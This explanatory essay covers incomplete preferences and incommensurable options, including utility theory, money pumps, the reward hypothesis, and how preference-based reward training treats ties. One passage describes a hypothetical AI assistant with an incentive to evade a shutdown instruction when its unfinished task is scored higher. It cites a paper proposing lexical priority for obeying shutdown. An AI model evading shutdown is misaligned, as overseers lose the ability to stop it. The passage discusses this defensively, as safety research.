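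*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, a 2021 paper, represents preferences with a set of utility functions, where x is at least as preferred as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the set. Like Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings, this distinguishes indifference, where every function gives a tie, from incommensurability, where the functions disagree about which option is better. The person also counts as preferring x if some functions rank it higher and the rest give a tie.

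Two weightings are enough for the chooser. The table adds a fourth option, a compromise career such as running a small concert agency, which scores 5.8 for both money and art.

| Option | Money | Art | Score with 0.4 on money | Score with 0.6 on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Improved law | 11 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Music | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Compromise | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

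Both weightings rank improved law above law, so she prefers improved law. One weighting ranks law above music and the other ranks music above law, so she has no ranking between them. The same is true of improved law and music.

The two weights also predict when she will stop hesitating. If the legal career's money score rises to 14, the legal career ties with music in the first column and stays well ahead in the second, so she prefers it. If the score falls below about 7.3, music is ahead in both columns. An observer who varied the salary and noted where her hesitation began and ended could work out the two weights from her answers. The theorem likewise goes from a person's rankings to functions that fit them, and it doesn't establish whether weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are reasonable.

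The result would be different if the analyst used money as one function and art as the other. The agent would then prefer one career to another only if it was at least as good for both money and art and better for one of them. Improved law would still be preferred to law, but no salary, however large, would make the legal career better than music. For most people who hesitate between two careers, a large enough salary would make a difference, so the functions have to include some trade-off between the values.

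The theorem also applies to gambles. If the scores in the table are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, then on both weightings a coin toss between law and music is worth 6 and the compromise is worth 5.8. The chooser therefore prefers the coin toss to the compromise, although she prefers neither law nor music to it. Someone who finds this unattractive, perhaps because she wants some money and some art in the same life, would need utility functions that do not just add the two scores.

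Dubra and colleagues show that the set of functions is unique in a well-defined sense, although different lists can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the equal weighting to the table would change nothing, because its score is always halfway between the other two, so whenever those two rank a pair of options the same way, it does too. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, connects the set to Aumann's approach by proving that one can choose every function in it to satisfy Aumann's condition. The weight of 0.4 on its own does not quite satisfy it, because when the money score of law is exactly 14, she prefers law to music but that weighting gives them a tie. Using all the weights strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 instead removes the tie and leaves her preferences unchanged.

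Two functions may not be enough for a longer list of options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that finding the smallest number of functions needed for a finite, partly ranked list is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all large lists. They avoid the problem by assuming that the designer knows how many objectives matter, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car.

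The functions also need not belong to one person. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions economic cases in which the "decision maker" is really several agents, each with a utility function. The table could describe one chooser who cannot settle how much money matters, or a married couple, one of whom always uses the first column and the other the second. The couple agree on exactly the pairs that the single chooser ranks and disagree on those the chooser leaves unranked, but each of them has a complete ranking. The set of functions is the same in both cases, so a designer who needs to distinguish incommensurability from disagreement has to record who made each judgement.

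### When one value outranks any amount of another

The hospital that puts lives before money poses a different problem for utility functions. Its managers can rank every plan, so their preferences are complete, but no ordinary expected utility function can represent those preferences once the plans involve risk.

Suppose the managers compare plans by the average number of lives saved and use cost only to break ties. Plan A saves ten lives and costs one million, plan B saves ten and costs two million, and plan C saves nine and costs one million. The managers rank A first, then B, then C. Now suppose they must choose between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The lottery saves 9 + p lives on average, so they choose B whenever p is below 1. When p is 1, the lottery is the same as plan A and they choose it, so no value of p makes them indifferent.

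Expected utility requires such a break-even point. If A has utility 1, C has 0 and B has 0.999, the managers are indifferent at p = 0.999. They would accept a one in 2,000 chance of losing a life to save a million. Moving B closer to A makes the acceptable risk smaller but never removes it. The continuity axiom, also called the Archimedean condition, is the requirement that a break-even point exists. The second name comes from the principle that enough copies of any positive quantity will exceed any other quantity. Lexical priority, which Griffin called trumping, violates this condition.

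Without risk, a single score may still work. If every plan costs less than ten million, the managers can score each plan by its lives saved minus its cost in tens of millions. One extra life then always outweighs any saving. This method depends on lives coming in whole numbers. Averages can take any value between nine and ten, and each value would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the scores of cheaper and more expensive plans. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but there are more values between nine and ten than there are fractions, so the stretches cannot all fit.

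The remedy is to give each option a list of numbers and compare the lists the way words are ordered in a dictionary, looking at the second entry only if the first entries tie. In 1953 the mathematician Melvin Hausner developed an expected utility theory of this kind, without the continuity axiom. But a dictionary order ranks every pair of options, so it would not help with the two careers. Law would rank above music if money came first, however good the music was, and below it if art came first. A set of ordinary utility functions would not help with the hospital either. If every function in the set gave B at least as much utility as the lottery for each p below 1, every function would also have to give B at least as much utility as A.

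An agent might need both remedies, and Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that AI assistants do. An assistant has to learn from people who cannot rank every pair of options, which calls for incomplete preferences. It should also obey an instruction to shut down, however valuable its unfinished task. If obeying is worth 1,000 points and finishing the task is worth 1,001, the assistant has a reason to evade the shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority over the task.

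Lexical priority works badly under uncertainty. The hospital managers would have to reject a plan that saved a billion in costs but raised the average number of deaths by a billionth, since money counts only when the averages tie exactly. Real estimates hardly ever tie exactly, so cost would almost never matter. An assistant that gave absolute priority to minimising the chance of disobeying would have the same problem, and might never start its task.

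Continuity is also easy to get wrong in theories of incomplete preferences. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction that one theorem in his *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* was false as stated. The theorem holds under a stronger Archimedean assumption. It also holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two do for the chooser's careers.

### Whether scalar reward is enough

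Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, have also debated whether a single number can represent every goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. Such a reward is called scalar because it is a single number, unlike a vector, which has several.

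In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the separate conjecture that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence would emerge in an agent that learned to maximise reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a robot whose only goal was a clean kitchen would have to tell dirty utensils from clean ones and encourage children to make less mess. They thought the choice of reward might matter little, and that even a point for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help.

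Incommensurable options are not evidence against this conjecture, because an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become very capable even though pebbles do not measure what people care about. But Silver and colleagues also wrote that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and critics objected to this claim.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. For example, the compromise career in the table is Pareto-optimal, since no other option beats it on one objective without losing on the other. But an agent that maximised a weighted sum of money and art would never choose it, because under any weighting either law or music scores at least 6.

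This objection applies to adding up objectives, not to using one number. Scoring each career by the lower of its two marks gives the compromise 5.8 and the others 2, so the compromise wins. The problem returns when rewards arrive step by step, because the lower of two lifetime totals is not generally a sum of separate rewards for each year. The reward for a well-paid year would have to depend on how much money and art had come before.

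Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no scalar can represent lexical orderings in general, and that an agent trained on a scalar is slower to adapt when preferences change. An agent that has learned about speed and safety separately can adjust at once when the passenger is suddenly in a hurry, while an agent that has seen only their sum has to learn again. Animals also seem to use several signals, since pain requires an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues describe scalar reward as the special case in which there is only one reward, and reject the claim that it is the general case.

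These are good reasons for keeping objectives separate, but none of them requires options that an agent cannot rank. Vamplew and colleagues assume that some measure of utility captures the desired trade-offs between objectives, and such a measure can rank every pair of options. Whether an agent with several rewards has incomplete preferences depends on how it combines those rewards.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions the hypothesis is true. They defined a goal as a preference relation over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's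 theory also requires.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two an agent prefers. A goal with a limit built into it can violate this. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest earnings it can get as long as its average safety margin is not negative. Plan A earns 1 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns 3 with a margin of −1, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing but has a margin of 1. A coin toss between A and C earns 0.5 on average, while one between B and C earns 1.5 and has an average margin of 0. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm prefers the one with B. Because this violates independence, no scalar reward represents the firm's goal, even though the firm can rank all the options it compares.

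Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor γ that depends on that step. For example, someone might face even odds of a good or a dull evening and have to wait an hour before one of them. If γ is 1, they do not mind which evening the wait precedes. Without this axiom, the other four still guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the whole history so far.

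The person choosing between the law and the clarinet violates the first axiom, and the hospital violates the fourth. The theorem also applies when a designer holds the preferences and the agent only pursues them. If the designer does not rank two outcomes, no reward of this kind can convey that to the agent.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion about values. Anyone who writes down a reward function has to settle how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast, even if the two have no common measure. They ask researchers to know what using rewards rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose giving up rewards. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem but objects to the reward hypothesis on other grounds,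 concerning how evolution produces goals without aiming at any. The theorem has held up, so the open question is which goals satisfy its axioms.

### What a single score can still do

The proof shows that one function cannot exactly represent incomplete preferences, but it does not rule out a useful approximation. If a function meets Aumann's condition, the person will not prefer any other option on the list to the one with the highest score, because an option she preferred would have scored higher. With equal weights, the function picks improved law, and she prefers no other option to it. A single score may be enough for a program that only has to find one acceptable option.

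The same score cannot identify all the acceptable options. Improved law, music and the compromise are all acceptable to her, since she prefers no option in the table to any of them. A program that reported only the highest-scoring option would leave out the other two, and one that presented the scores as her ranking would mislead her about her preferences.

A reward can also reproduce behaviour without representing the preferences behind it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives the simple case in which the goal is to follow one fixed rule, and the designer sets the reward at +1 for each action that follows the rule and −1 for any other. An agent trained on such a reward could take up the clarinet and practise every day, just as a person who had found neither career better might. An observer would see no difference between them until the legal career improved or the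 person reconsidered.

The proof also concerns the chooser's preferences, not directly what is good for her. Those who believe in a hidden ranking can accept every step and still say that a single function describes the true value of the careers. They would have to add that her preferences do not match that function, and that a system trained to match her preferences would be learning something else. The proof does not settle whether she is irrational to leave the careers unranked.

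The approximation is better when a person leaves fewer pairs unranked. Goodman grants that the utility model may predict many choices well, especially those between amounts of money. If designers could identify the hard choices beforehand, they could use a single score for the rest. He doubts they can, because hard choices need not be important and no obvious feature identifies them. Someone may find it hard to choose between two desserts but easy to decide whom to marry.

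## Whether a rational agent must rank every pair of options

The chooser's preferences between law and music do not fit a single utility function, but perhaps she should not have such preferences. If reason requires a complete ranking, her hesitation is a mistake, and a system that learns from her should supply the missing ranking. One argument for this requirement is that people with incomplete preferences can reason their way into needless losses. Another starts from the fact that everyone eventually chooses.

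### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free. Ruth Chang suggested one for incomplete preferences in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson develops the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose the chooser holds an offer of improved law. She prefers it to law but has no preference between music and either legal job. A trader tells her beforehand about two trades she will be offered.

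1. She may swap improved law for music. She prefers neither, so she may accept.
2. If she has accepted, she may swap music for law. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept.
3. She now has law, although she could have kept improved law by refusing the first swap. She is worse off by her own lights.

Indifference would have protected her. Someone indifferent between improved law and music would prefer music to law and so refuse the second swap.

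Besides her preferences, the argument assumes that an agent who prefers neither of two options may pick either, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. It also assumes that each choice should depend only on the options still open, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The last premise is that if preferences would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a trader.

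The first premise depends on what justifies a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts optimisation, which requires a justified choice to be at least as good as every alternative, with maximisation, which requires only that it be no worse than any of them. Under optimisation, neither swap would be justified, but neither would keeping improved law, because it is not at least as good as music. Chang holds that picking either option can be justified when the two are on a par, but not when they are incomparable. Most people who think the chooser can reasonably take either job will therefore accept the premise.

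Even so, she does not have to make both swaps. She can keep the improved law job, or take the music job and stop there, without losing anything in her own view. The trader also takes a risk, since he may only exchange one good job for another.

Gustafsson accepts this and constructs a pump that does force her. It relies on a rule of precaution: do not pass up an option if going on could lead to something worse and could not lead to anything you prefer. In the simple pump, this rule protects the chooser by telling her to refuse the first swap. But in a longer series it works against her. Suppose she holds a legal job at $102,000, and the trader announces four replacements, each of which he will offer only if she refuses the one before:

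1. the legal job at $101,000
2. the legal job at $100,000
3. an orchestra post
4. the same orchestra post at slightly lower pay

She has no preference between any of the legal jobs and either version of the orchestra post. If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her $102,000.

She works backwards from the last offer. At that point she might keep her job or take the worse orchestra post, since she prefers neither to the other. At the third offer, refusing could therefore leave her with the worse post and could not get her anything she prefers to the better one, so she would accept. So the second offer is in effect a choice between the $100,000 job and the better orchestra post, and she might take either. At the first offer, refusing could leave her with $100,000 and could not get her anything she prefers to the $101,000 job, so under the rule she must accept, and she gives up $1,000 for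 nothing.

She could refuse all four offers. She falls into the trap only because she expects to pick arbitrarily later. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain that she will follow a tie-breaking rule and so sees no need for precaution. He replies that this certainty would block his argument only if breaking the rule were irrational, and separability implies that it would not be. The dispute therefore depends on whether earlier decisions can constrain later ones.

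### Refusing what is worse than a past option

Elliott Thornley thinks a rational agent can have incomplete preferences, leaving some pairs of options unranked. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI safety proves their common claim that an advanced agent must maximise expected utility or risk needless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes that preferences are complete and has nothing to do with losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they have premises that an agent with incomplete preferences can reject.

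Thornley proposes that such an agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the chooser refuses law after swapping improved law for music. This does not go against her preferences, because she never preferred law to music.

He also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A and allowed C, while the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would not have moved on.

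The policy also defeats the four-offer pump. At the last offer, the chooser has already turned down the better orchestra post, so she won't take the worse one. At the second offer, she has turned down $101,000, so she won't take $100,000. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either her original job or the better orchestra post. Neither is worse for her than $101,000, so she no longer has any reason to pay.

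Gustafsson rejects this use of the past. He argues that once the chooser has given up improved law, it is a sunk cost and should not affect her next decision. If two people have the same preferences, and both hold music and can swap it for law, it seems odd that one may swap and the other may not just because one of them once held improved law.

The comparison with sunk costs is imperfect, though. Someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket does something she would rather not do. The chooser never does, because under the policy she only chooses among options that her preferences leave open. If the objection to incomplete preferences is that they lead to losses, a policy that prevents the losses answers it. Gustafsson can still maintain that the policy is irrational, but only for a reason other than the losses.

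Others have tried to explain why a past choice should matter. John Broome suggests that in choosing music over improved law, the chooser also decides for music over any worse legal job. She can later change her mind without being irrational if she rejects her earlier decision, even if she ends up worse off. Her position is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career needs commitment, so someone who keeps switching is in effect choosing no career at all. Chang thinks that when a person's given reasons don't settle a choice, she can create new ones by committing to an option. Hsieh's and Chang's explanations suit careers better than desserts. On both, the chooser may come to rank the options, but only after she has chosen.

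Another worry is that Thornley's policy makes the agent's preferences effectively complete. Within one series of trades, the chooser behaves as if she ranked music above law. But if she had started with music and turned nothing down, she could have swapped it for law. No single utility function that ranks improved law above law fits both decisions, because the first requires music to rank above law and the second requires law to rank at least as high as music. An observer would have to see both decisions to notice this.

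Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so those arguments also depend on the argument for completeness. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) adds that it matters for the transitivity argument whether the clarinettist's preferences are incomplete or only indeterminate.

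Gustafsson does not think completeness is too demanding. In his view, people do not need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator does not store every sum, as long as they would arrive at a ranking if they compared the options. But the chooser has compared the two careers and has not arrived at a ranking. The money pump argument also would not establish which ranking she should adopt, since she would be safe from the pump if she ranked law above music, music above law, or the two exactly equal. Even if the argument succeeded, a learner that assigned her one of these rankings would need other reasons for choosing it.

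### Choosing without preferring

Economists can object that the chooser must have a ranking, because she will end up in one career or the other. If she takes the legal job, she gives up some art for some money, so she evidently has an exchange rate between them. Wang illustrates this reading of choices with a shopper who takes three apples and four oranges over five apples and two oranges at the same price. Samuelson defines preferences by choices, so on his definition the shopper prefers the first bundle. But Samuelson's theory assumes completeness, so it cannot provide evidence for it.

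*Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) describes people facing hard choices as preferring each option in some respects but having no settled rate for trading one respect against another. They can still pick an option. Wang thinks tossing a coin is a perfectly good way to choose between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona with Gaudí's architecture. A coin toss would seem a poor way for Sartre's student to decide. He might deliberate instead and come to prefer one option without learning any new facts, but that would not show that he had preferred it all along.

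The test used in the small-improvement argument can also distinguish picking from preferring in an agent's behaviour. In Thornley's example, an agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she takes the album, that one choice doesn't show whether she preferred it, was indifferent or had no ranking. Further choices, with a dollar added to the egg or the album, can show which.

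The objector is right that choices reveal something about trade-offs. In the careers example, the chooser's reactions to different salaries narrowed her weight on money to between 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out many exchange rates but doesn't identify a single one. The objector could also treat her varying choices as noise around one exact rate. If the noise is large enough, adding a dollar changes how often she takes the egg by too little for anyone to notice, so it is hard to tell in practice whether she has an exact rate.

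Finally, the objector can keep Samuelson's definition. Completeness is then almost automatic, and a system that only has to predict purchases may need nothing more. But on that definition, a preference for the egg no longer implies that the person values it at least as much as the album, and it is no evidence that she would be content if a system gave her the egg every time.

### The dollar in the box

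*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a problem about incomplete preferences and risk. Suppose the owner of the album has no preference between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar to either one would not give her a preference. A coin toss has put the egg in one of two closed boxes and the album in the other, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The owner knows all this but not how the coin landed, and she may take one box.

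| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

Each box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left box adds a dollar either way. According to stochastic dominance, she must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances but with outcomes she prefers. So she must take the left box.

But if the coin landed heads, the left box holds the egg and a dollar, which she does not prefer to the album. If it landed tails, the left box holds the album and a dollar, which she does not prefer to the egg. A second principle, statewise maximality, permits her not to prefer one gamble to another if she would not prefer its outcome in any case, so she does not have to prefer the left box.

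The two principles conflict here only because her preferences are incomplete. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the dollar would make the left box better whether the coin landed heads or tails.

One argument for statewise maximality is that the chooser knows she would have no preference for the left box if she could see inside both, so she should have none now. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a simpler gamble, in which one ticket pays a dollar if a coin lands heads and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. She knows that she will prefer one of the tickets once the coin has landed, yet she should be indifferent between them now. So people should not always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information.

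They also look at the reasons behind her preferences. Suppose a lawyer earns $100,000 and a poet $30,000, but poetry is more fulfilling. The first gamble makes her a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second makes her a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, and pays an extra dollar either way. Both gambles give her the same chance of the more fulfilling career. The second pays $69,999 less on heads and $70,001 more on tails, so on average it pays a dollar more. Her combined reasons therefore favour the second gamble, although comparing the careers on heads alone, or on tails alone, doesn't show which gamble is better.

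Their main argument compares the right box with a third box, which holds the egg on heads and the album on tails but no dollar. The left box is better than the third by a dollar whichever way the coin landed. If she is indifferent between the third box and the right one, transitivity requires her to prefer the left box to the right one. Defenders of statewise maximality may deny that she is indifferent, so Francis and Gustafsson support the claim that she is with four gambles over three equally likely states. The version below uses an empty box as a prize that is worse than both the egg and the album.

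| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| 2 | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| 3 | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| 4 | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that a prize and nothing have swapped states. She can rank both the egg and the album against nothing, so it should not matter to her in which of two equally likely states she gets the prize. She is therefore indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. Those two differ only in which of the first two states gives the egg and which gives the album. Both give nothing in the third state, and if she can ignore that state, she is also indifferent between the third box and the right one.

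To resist this conclusion, a defender of statewise maximality must reject transitivity, the principle that she can ignore states with the same outcome, or ordinary reasoning about chances even for prizes she can rank. All three are hard to reject, so the case for taking the dollar is stronger than the case against. The encyclopedia, however, reports little consensus.

### Gambles on several values

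*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a harder case, even for those who take the dollar. Mira loves both marbles and matchsticks. She values each extra one about as much as the last, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she owns and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. If a coin toss decided which trade she made, she would gain one marble and one matchstick on average, which seems to favor the toss. But according to a principle called negative dominance, she should prefer a gamble only if she prefers one of its prizes to something the alternative might give her. Since she prefers neither trade to what she has, the principle implies that she should not prefer the toss.

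Lederman at first found it obvious that Mira need not want the coin toss, because the average does not reflect the fact that she never gains both things at once. But a further argument convinced him that there is a real puzzle. It starts with a gamble in which she is equally likely to gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles or lose four marbles. The gains and losses of each kind cancel out, so she should be indifferent between this gamble and what she has. An improved version also gives her four marbles whenever she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses marbles. She should prefer this version to what she has.

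In two of the improved gamble's four outcomes, she gains four matchsticks and either keeps all her marbles or loses four. These two average out to trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and the other two average out to the opposite trade. The improved gamble is therefore worth the same to her as a coin toss between the two trades, so she should want that coin toss after all. The argument averages only over outcomes that differ in one kind of object, but it also depends on the independence axiom, which concerns mixing gambles.

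Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. In their example, one option is a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the first job to the coin toss, even if she has no preference between that job and either of the jobs in the toss.

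Choosing by a set of utility functions also violates negative dominance, as when the chooser preferred a coin toss between law and music to the compromise career. It also favors taking the dollar in Hare's case, since the left box has a higher average utility on every function in the set. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) similarly refines Hare's rule for risky choices by considering all the coherent ways of completing a person's preferences.

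*Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for people with such preferences can satisfy a handful of constraints that each seem plausible. Lederman therefore asks whether his puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete. A complete ranking would remove the conflict, but so would giving up negative dominance or weakening independence, and it is not clear that either would be worse than requiring Mira to rank trades she cannot rank.

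The choice of principle affects what a learning system has to record about risky options. Under stochastic dominance, it needs to record only the probability of each outcome for each option, and it can recommend the left box without ranking the egg against the album. Under statewise maximality, it must also record which outcomes occur together, such as the egg being in one box whenever the album is in the other.

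## What training on comparisons does to incommensurable options

Suppose a company is building a careers assistant and hires the chooser as an annotator. A client has the same two offers she had, and the screen shows two draft replies, one recommending the legal career and the other the musical one. She has to click one to continue.

When she clicks on law, she may prefer it, she may have no preference and have clicked at random, or she may have started without a preference and talked herself into law while reading. The company records the same click in each case. Wang distinguishes the same three possibilities for a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona, and points out that nobody can tell from the choice alone which one occurred.

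*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that recorded preferences, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth. Annotators work under time pressure, the instructions may be ambiguous, and some annotators reward a reply for sounding confident even when it is wrong. These are reasons to expect errors, but an annotator who would have accepted either reply may make no error in choosing one.

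### What happens to undecided answers

Annotators do not always have to choose one option over the other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of very short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together in training, and left the pairs that people could not compare out of the database.

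Drago and colleagues call discarding undecided answers a common workaround, and object that developers who do this blame the indecision on the person's irrationality. They distinguish indecision caused by an ambiguous question, incomplete information or confusion from the indecision of someone who understands both options and sees a real conflict between them. Developers who discard these answers lose both kinds.

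Some datasets for language models go through heavier filtering. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), several annotators rated how strongly they preferred one reply to another. For 22% of the pairs the overall preference was zero, for example because two annotators slightly preferred one reply and a third slightly preferred the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded these pairs from reward model training as too uncertain. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.489 in the raw answers and 0.878 after this and other filtering.

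*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) draws on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Its compilers dropped any pair for which at least one annotator said neither reply was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three answers that agreed most. If those three still differed widely, they dropped the pair as probably too subjective or badly judged.

These filters make sense if split or undecided answers come from carelessness, but if they come from the difficulty of the choice, the filters remove the evidence of it. The reward model still ranks the two careers, because it gives each reply a score, and the gap between law and music then depends on what the model has learned about other replies. The filtering also explains part of the higher agreement figure, since the compilers removed pairs on which people did not agree.

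Developers could keep ties instead. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry formula to include ties as a third outcome, but does not test it on a real dataset of human ties, because collecting one is slow and expensive. A tie in this model still means that two scores are close together on one scale, which describes indifference but not the chooser's attitude to law and music.

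When people can declare a draw, it is often unclear what they mean by it. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 160,000 contests in which a user put a question to two anonymous language models and then picked a winner or declared a draw. Between 30% and 40% were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Skipping these updates made predictions of later results 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms.

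In a sample of 3,000 contests, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected how often users declared a draw. Users were less likely to declare one on the most subjective questions, where hard choices seem most likely. So most of these draws probably mean that both models got an easy question right, and some hard choices may have been recorded as wins.

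### Fitting scores to a hard choice

Suppose the company keeps every answer and has the chooser compare law, music and improved law many times. She picks law over music half the time, and she also picks improved law over music half the time. She picks improved law over law 95% of the time, and the other 5% are slips.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 95% share corresponds to a score gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and an even split to a gap of zero. If law and music have the same score and improved law is 2.94 points above law, then improved law is also 2.94 points above music. The formula would then predict that she picks improved law over music 95% of the time, but she picks it 50% of the time.

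No scores fit all three figures, so training produces a compromise. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about −0.66 for law, 0 for music and 0.66 for improved law. At the best fit, each option's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. For example, improved law wins a share of 0.50 against music and 0.95 against law, while the fitted scores predict 0.66 and 0.79, and both pairs add up to 1.45.

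| Comparison | Her choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Law over music | 50% | 34% |
| Improved law over music | 50% | 66% |
| Improved law over law | 95% | 79% |

The reward model ranks improved law above music and music above law, although she has neither preference. It also understates the one preference she does have, for improved law over law. More answers in the same proportions would not fix this, because the scores would settle on the same values.

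The scores depend on how often the company asks about each pair. If it asked about the two legal jobs ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, the model would predict 92% for improved law over law, which is nearly right. But it would also predict 78% for improved law over music. Asking more questions about one pair would thus strengthen the predicted preference in another pair, where she has none.

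The next stage of training can magnify the error. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to recommend music or improved law. If the company trains it on the original scores with β, the strength of training, set to 5, it will then recommend improved law about 96% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a similar pattern in reward models trained on real comparisons. When they trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority votes, it gave the reply it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning where annotators had agreed on a preference, and 66% where most annotators had called a tie. The match with the chooser's figures is a coincidence. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it always uses the higher-scored reply and so cannot fall below 50%. Training on every annotator's answer instead of the majority vote lowered the two figures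 to 67% and 58%, which still leaves little difference between a clear preference and a tie.

### Four readings of an even split

Suppose the company pools the answers of many annotators, and replies recommending law beat replies recommending music half the time. The annotators may be indifferent between the careers, find them incommensurable, or be uncertain, perhaps because they don't know how secure the client's musical career would be. Or they may be divided, with half firmly preferring law and half firmly preferring music. The formula gives a score gap of zero in all four cases. Divided opinion is common, since Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in more than 30% of the examples they studied.

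When the answers are pooled, slightly improving the legal career, as in the small-improvement argument, is not enough to tell these readings apart. In a divided population, a small raise would change hardly anyone's choice between law and music, but nearly everyone would prefer the better-paid legal job to the original one. The pooled figures could be 50%, 50% and 95%, the same as the chooser's. The company therefore has to record who gave each answer and ask several further questions.

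| Reading | The same person answers again | Annotators learn more facts | The legal job gets a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Her answer varies | The split stays even | Most people pick law |
| Incommensurability | Her answer varies | The split stays even | The split stays nearly even |
| Uncertainty | Her answer may vary | People move towards one career | The split may stay nearly even |
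| Divided population | She repeats her answer | The split stays nearly even | The split stays nearly even |

These are only tendencies, and they can mislead. If the chooser talked herself into law the first time, she may keep choosing it, and the company would conclude that she had preferred it all along. An indifferent annotator might overlook the raise, so the company should also check that she prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one.

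An annotator's answers may also vary because she sometimes reads "better" as "more helpful" and sometimes as "less harmful." A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, suggests that developers name a single covering consideration, such as which reply is better for humanity. When a user asks how to build a bomb, helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common scale, but refusing is clearly better for humanity. Naming the consideration would remove one source of even splits, but it would not help the chooser, who knows that she is comparing the two careers overall and still cannot rank them.

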